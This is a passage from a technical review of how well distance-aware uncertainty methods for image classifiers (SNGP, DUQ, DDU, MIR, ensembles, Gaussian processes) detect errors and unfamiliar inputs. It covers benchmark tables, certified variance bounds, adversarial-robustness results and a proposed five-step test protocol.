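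Postels and colleagues call OOD detection model-agnostic because a detector can do it well while ignoring the classifier's predictions. For example, a separate program that recognises house numbers would score well in the table's OOD detection column. The researchers therefore also tested whether uncertainty indicates when the classifier is wrong.

### Graded corruption

For this test, Postels and colleagues used photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs and scenes from a driving simulator. In the simulator, the networks trained on midday scenes and were tested on scenes in which the sun gradually sank to 5 degrees below the horizon or the rain gradually grew heavier.

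Here the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Postels and colleagues call this measure calibration, but it depends only on the order of the uncertainties. They chose the AUROC because the uncertainties from most of these methods are not probabilities.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Simulated driving |
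|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not train | did not train | not tested |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

Ensembles and dropout generally did best, though dropout took about twelve times as long per image as SNGP. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently beat the ordinary network, but in their simulated driving results it scored very slightly below that network. DDU scored 0.467 on the same task, which is worse than chance.

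DDU's uncertainty may still rise with distance despite its poor scores. The test used only DDU's feature density, not the softmax entropy that accompanies it. Distance alone also doesn't determine whether a prediction is correct, since a classifier can be wrong about an ambiguous image that closely resembles its training data and right about a clear picture of a dog against an unusual background. Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the features contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct.

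They also describe a case where the single-pass methods helped. When the sun was below the horizon, the networks tended to label the entire sky as a building. The ordinary network was the most confident in this mistake, while dropout, SNGP and MIR were better at recognising wrong predictions.

The tested networks had only loose distance constraints, which is one reason for caution. Postels and colleagues chose each constraint to minimise the loss on familiar validation data. This gave spectral normalization bounds of 6 or 7 for SNGP and DDU, far above the range in which residual networks are guaranteed to preserve distances. For DUQ, it set the gradient penalty to zero. The comparison is therefore better evidence about these methods as people use them than about networks that preserve distances.

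SNGP looks better in Bui and Liu's later comparison, which measures expected calibration error, a metric that depends on the size of the predicted probabilities. The last column covers CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.239 | 0.103 | 0.064 |
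| Ensemble | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| SNGP | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| Density-Softmax | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.042 | 0.016 |

SNGP cut the error on corrupted images by about half or more and slightly outperformed the ensemble, but it did no better than the ordinary network on the new photographs. Results on artificially corrupted images may therefore be a poor predictor of performance under the milder changes that occur in practice.

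Bui and Liu also found that the feature density fell with each increase in corruption severity. This check is closer to a test of distance-awareness than the calibration error is. But they compared whole distributions of images, so the density of some individual images could still have risen.

### Varying the strength of the constraint

If these methods work because they preserve distances, changing the strength of the constraint should change the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small network of three hidden layers. They varied the spectral normalization bound from 1 to 15 for SNGP and DDU, the weight of the gradient penalty from 0 to 0.5 for DUQ, and the weight of the reconstruction loss from 0 to 100 for MIR. They then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, in steps of 20, and measured how well uncertainty ranked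 the errors.

The rank correlation between the constraint and this score was 0.96 for MIR, 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. Postels and colleagues conclude that only MIR shows a clear benefit from a stronger constraint, and that the strength of distance constraints does not correlate strongly with calibration or OOD detection. But DUQ's −0.83 is a strong correlation in the undesired direction. For SNGP and DDU, a smaller bound means a stronger constraint, and Postels and colleagues do not make clear whether they correlated the score with the bound or with the strength of the constraint. Either way, because the signs are opposite, tightening the constraint tended to help one of these two methods and harm the other.

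They suggest that distance constraints fail because they rely on Euclidean distance, which means little for high-dimensional data such as images. This explanation is plausible for photographs but weaker for handwritten digits, where copying the label of the nearest training image in Euclidean distance is right about 95% of the time or more.

The experiment's design could also explain the result. The small network had no skip connections, so spectral normalization could not prevent feature collapse. Rotation is also an odd measure of distance from the training data, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and a 0 or an 8 hardly changes. The result is good evidence against tuning the spectral bound to improve uncertainty estimates, but it is only a weak test of the theory of bi-Lipschitz networks.

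In tests on CIFAR-10, Bui and Liu found that increasing the gradient penalty's weight from 0 to 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 reduced the calibration error on corrupted images from 0.086 to 0.060, 0.047 and 0.039. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 95.0%, while accuracy on corrupted images rose from 77.0% to 80.0%.

This contradicts a general claim that constraint strength does not matter, but it does not show that preserving distances was the cause. Bui and Liu estimated upper bounds on the feature map's Lipschitz constant of 4.5 million without the penalty and 2.8 million with it, although the penalty is meant to produce a constant of 1. The true constants may be much smaller. The higher accuracy on corrupted images suggests that the penalty mainly made the features less sensitive to corruption.

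### Testing the error bars of Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a joint distribution for any set of new values, so one can test whether its error bars have the right size. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, do this with the Mahalanobis distance,

χ² = (f − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f contains the held-out values, μ their predicted means and K their predicted covariance matrix. If the model is right, χ² follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of held-out values. Using K allows for the fact that errors at nearby inputs tend to occur together.

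One study drew a function from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2), fitted three models to noisy observations of it, and tested each on 80 held-out points.

| Kernel of the fitted model | χ² | Probability of a value at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 129 | 0.0004 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 85.8 | 0.31 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 80.7 | 0.46 |

The Gaussian kernel clearly failed, but its predicted curve stayed fairly close to the test points, so checking the mean prediction alone might have missed the problem. The Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 passed despite being slightly too smooth.

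χ² can be reasonable even when the errors are too large in some places and too small in others. Graziani and Ngom therefore also transformed the errors into 80 independent components, which should each follow a standard normal distribution, and examined their spread. The Gaussian kernel failed this check too, because it produced too many extreme values.

In work on materials design, poor error bars slowed the search. An algorithm that used a Gaussian process to choose experiments needed 136 rounds to reach its target, but 18 when it could add terms to the kernel after repeated failures of the χ² test.

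Graziani and Ngom warn that a successful validation applies only to inputs like those in the held-out data. Points held out at random usually lie close to training points, so they provide little evidence about uncertainty far from the training data. A test of distance-awareness should instead hold out whole regions of the input space.

### Certified bounds for Gaussian processes

Tests on samples can miss a small region where uncertainty drops sharply. For a Gaussian process, one can prove limits on such drops. Let φ be the kernel's feature map, and let the prior variance be 1. The posterior variance is

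V(x) = min over weights u of ( ‖φ(x) − Σ uᵢφ(xᵢ)‖² + σ² Σ uᵢ² ).

Its square root is the distance from a point to a flat subspace, if we add coordinates for the noise. Such a distance cannot change by more than the point moves, so for the Gaussian kernel

|√V(x) − √V(x′)| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖/l.

If a Gaussian process has a posterior standard deviation of 0.95 at an unfamiliar input, moving the input by a tenth of a lengthscale cannot reduce the standard deviation below 0.85. When the Gaussian process uses a network's features instead of raw inputs, the limit on this change is multiplied by the network's Lipschitz constant and may become too loose to be useful.

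*Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that the unknown function itself falls by more than δ anywhere in a small region around a test input. Checking points one at a time understates this risk. For example, if ten independent values each stay within a limit with probability 0.85, the probability that all ten do is only 0.20.

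Their bound is exp(−η²/(2ξ)), where ξ is the largest variance of the change within the region. η is δ minus both the largest fall in the posterior mean and a bound on the expected size of the largest random fluctuation. The bound requires η to be positive. For example, if δ = 1, the mean falls by at most 0.2, the fluctuation term is 0.3 and ξ = 0.04, then η = 0.5 and the probability is at most 0.044.

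Cardelli and colleagues also studied how much the posterior variance can rise near three images of handwritten digits when only one small patch of each image may change. They divided the largest variance in this region by the variance at the original image. This ratio rose as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 images, but it fell quickly with kernels that correspond to deeper networks. They infer that rejecting inputs with high variance may become a weaker defence against manipulated images as models get deeper. This evidence is indirect, because someone trying to evade the defence would look for the lowest variance in the region, not the highest.

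Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, compute lower and upper bounds on the posterior mean and variance over a region of inputs. They enclose the kernel between simpler functions whose extremes are easy to find. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the region in two and repeats this on each part. It provably comes within any chosen tolerance of the true extremes in finitely many steps, and its bounds are valid even if it stops early.

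They use these bounds mainly to check whether a classifier's decision stays the same throughout a region. In their experiments, more accurate posterior approximations generally gave more robust decisions. A stable decision is not evidence of distance-awareness, but the lower bound on the variance could certify that a model remains uncertain everywhere near an unfamiliar input.

The main obstacle is the number of input coordinates. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of coordinates that may vary. Splitting each of 100 coordinates in two would produce about 10³⁰ regions.

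Estimating the risk from derivatives takes less computation. *Stable Bayesian Optimisation via Direct Stability Quantification* (Shilton, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the derivatives of a Gaussian process to estimate the probability that a small error in an industrial setting, such as an oven temperature, would change the output too much. This method measures the sensitivity of the function, not of its uncertainty.

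### Small changes that hide an unfamiliar input

For neural networks, researchers usually search for failures instead of proving limits. Zeng, Yue and colleagues looked for small changes to an unfamiliar image that make a model confident about it, assuming full access to the model, in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Each model rejected images when its confidence was below 90%, and the table shows the share rejected before and after the changes.

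| Method | Letters, before | Letters, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

The models in the letter test were trained on handwritten digits, and those in the house-number test on CIFAR-10. In the house-number test, no pixel value changed by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image's Euclidean distance to the nearest training image could therefore change by at most 0.89, whereas typical CIFAR-10 photographs are about 20 apart. These small pixel changes removed nearly all of SNGP's rejections, so its uncertainty cannot have varied gradually with pixel distance.

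No method was reliably robust. DUE resisted most changes to house numbers but almost none to letters. When Zeng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.063 per pixel value, DUQ rejected only 4% of the house numbers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) also reports that small changes quickly degraded DUQ's uncertainty on unfamiliar images.

Two features of the experiment make the methods harder to compare. Zeng and colleagues rescaled outputs that were not probabilities so that they summed to 1, which can hide when DUQ places an image far from every class. For example, if DUQ's certainty is 0.001 for one class and 0.00001 for each of nine others, rescaling gives the leading class 92%. They also used a weaker search for the ensembles.

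The searches did not always find the worst case. When Zeng and colleagues allowed larger changes to the house numbers, the ordinary ensemble's rejection rate rose from 39% to 76%. (The 39% comes from a separate table and differs slightly from the 43% above.) A perfect search would not have produced this rise, because the larger set of allowed changes includes all the smaller ones. High rejection rates under these searches therefore do not prove that a method is robust.

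An ensemble trained on altered images rejected 98% of the original house numbers and still rejected 90% after they were altered. Such training improves resistance to small changes, but it does not address the opposite fault, which Smith and colleagues found when they searched for distant images with similar features.

### A test protocol

A test of distance-awareness could combine these methods in five steps.

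1. State the distance and the summary of uncertainty before running the test. This rules out choosing a distance afterwards because the model happens to follow it. For images, pixel distance is easy to reproduce, while a distance between features from another network may be closer to meaning.

2. Measure uncertainty along paths that lead away from the data, including paths into gaps between clusters. Find the nearest training point again at each step, and record flat stretches separately from rises. This rules out constant uncertainty, early ceilings and false low points on those paths. Rare failures may remain: if 1,000 random paths show none, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

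3. Train otherwise identical models with the constraint at several strengths, including none, and repeat each training run. The network should be one to which the distance guarantee applies, and one should also measure how much its features stretch and shrink distances. If the distortion changes but the uncertainty does not improve, this rules out preserved distances as the reason for the method's success.

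4. Search for small changes that make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, and for large changes that leave the features almost the same. A single success rules out the claim that uncertainty follows distance everywhere. An unsuccessful search rules out very little, so a certified bound is better where one can compute it.

5. Measure calibration separately at each level of shift. This rules out uncertainty that rises in the right order but by the wrong amount. Pooling the levels can hide such errors. If a model is always 80% confident, but is right 95% of the time on mildly shifted images and 65% on severely shifted ones, its pooled calibration error is zero when the two groups are equally large. Measured separately, the error is 0.15 in both.
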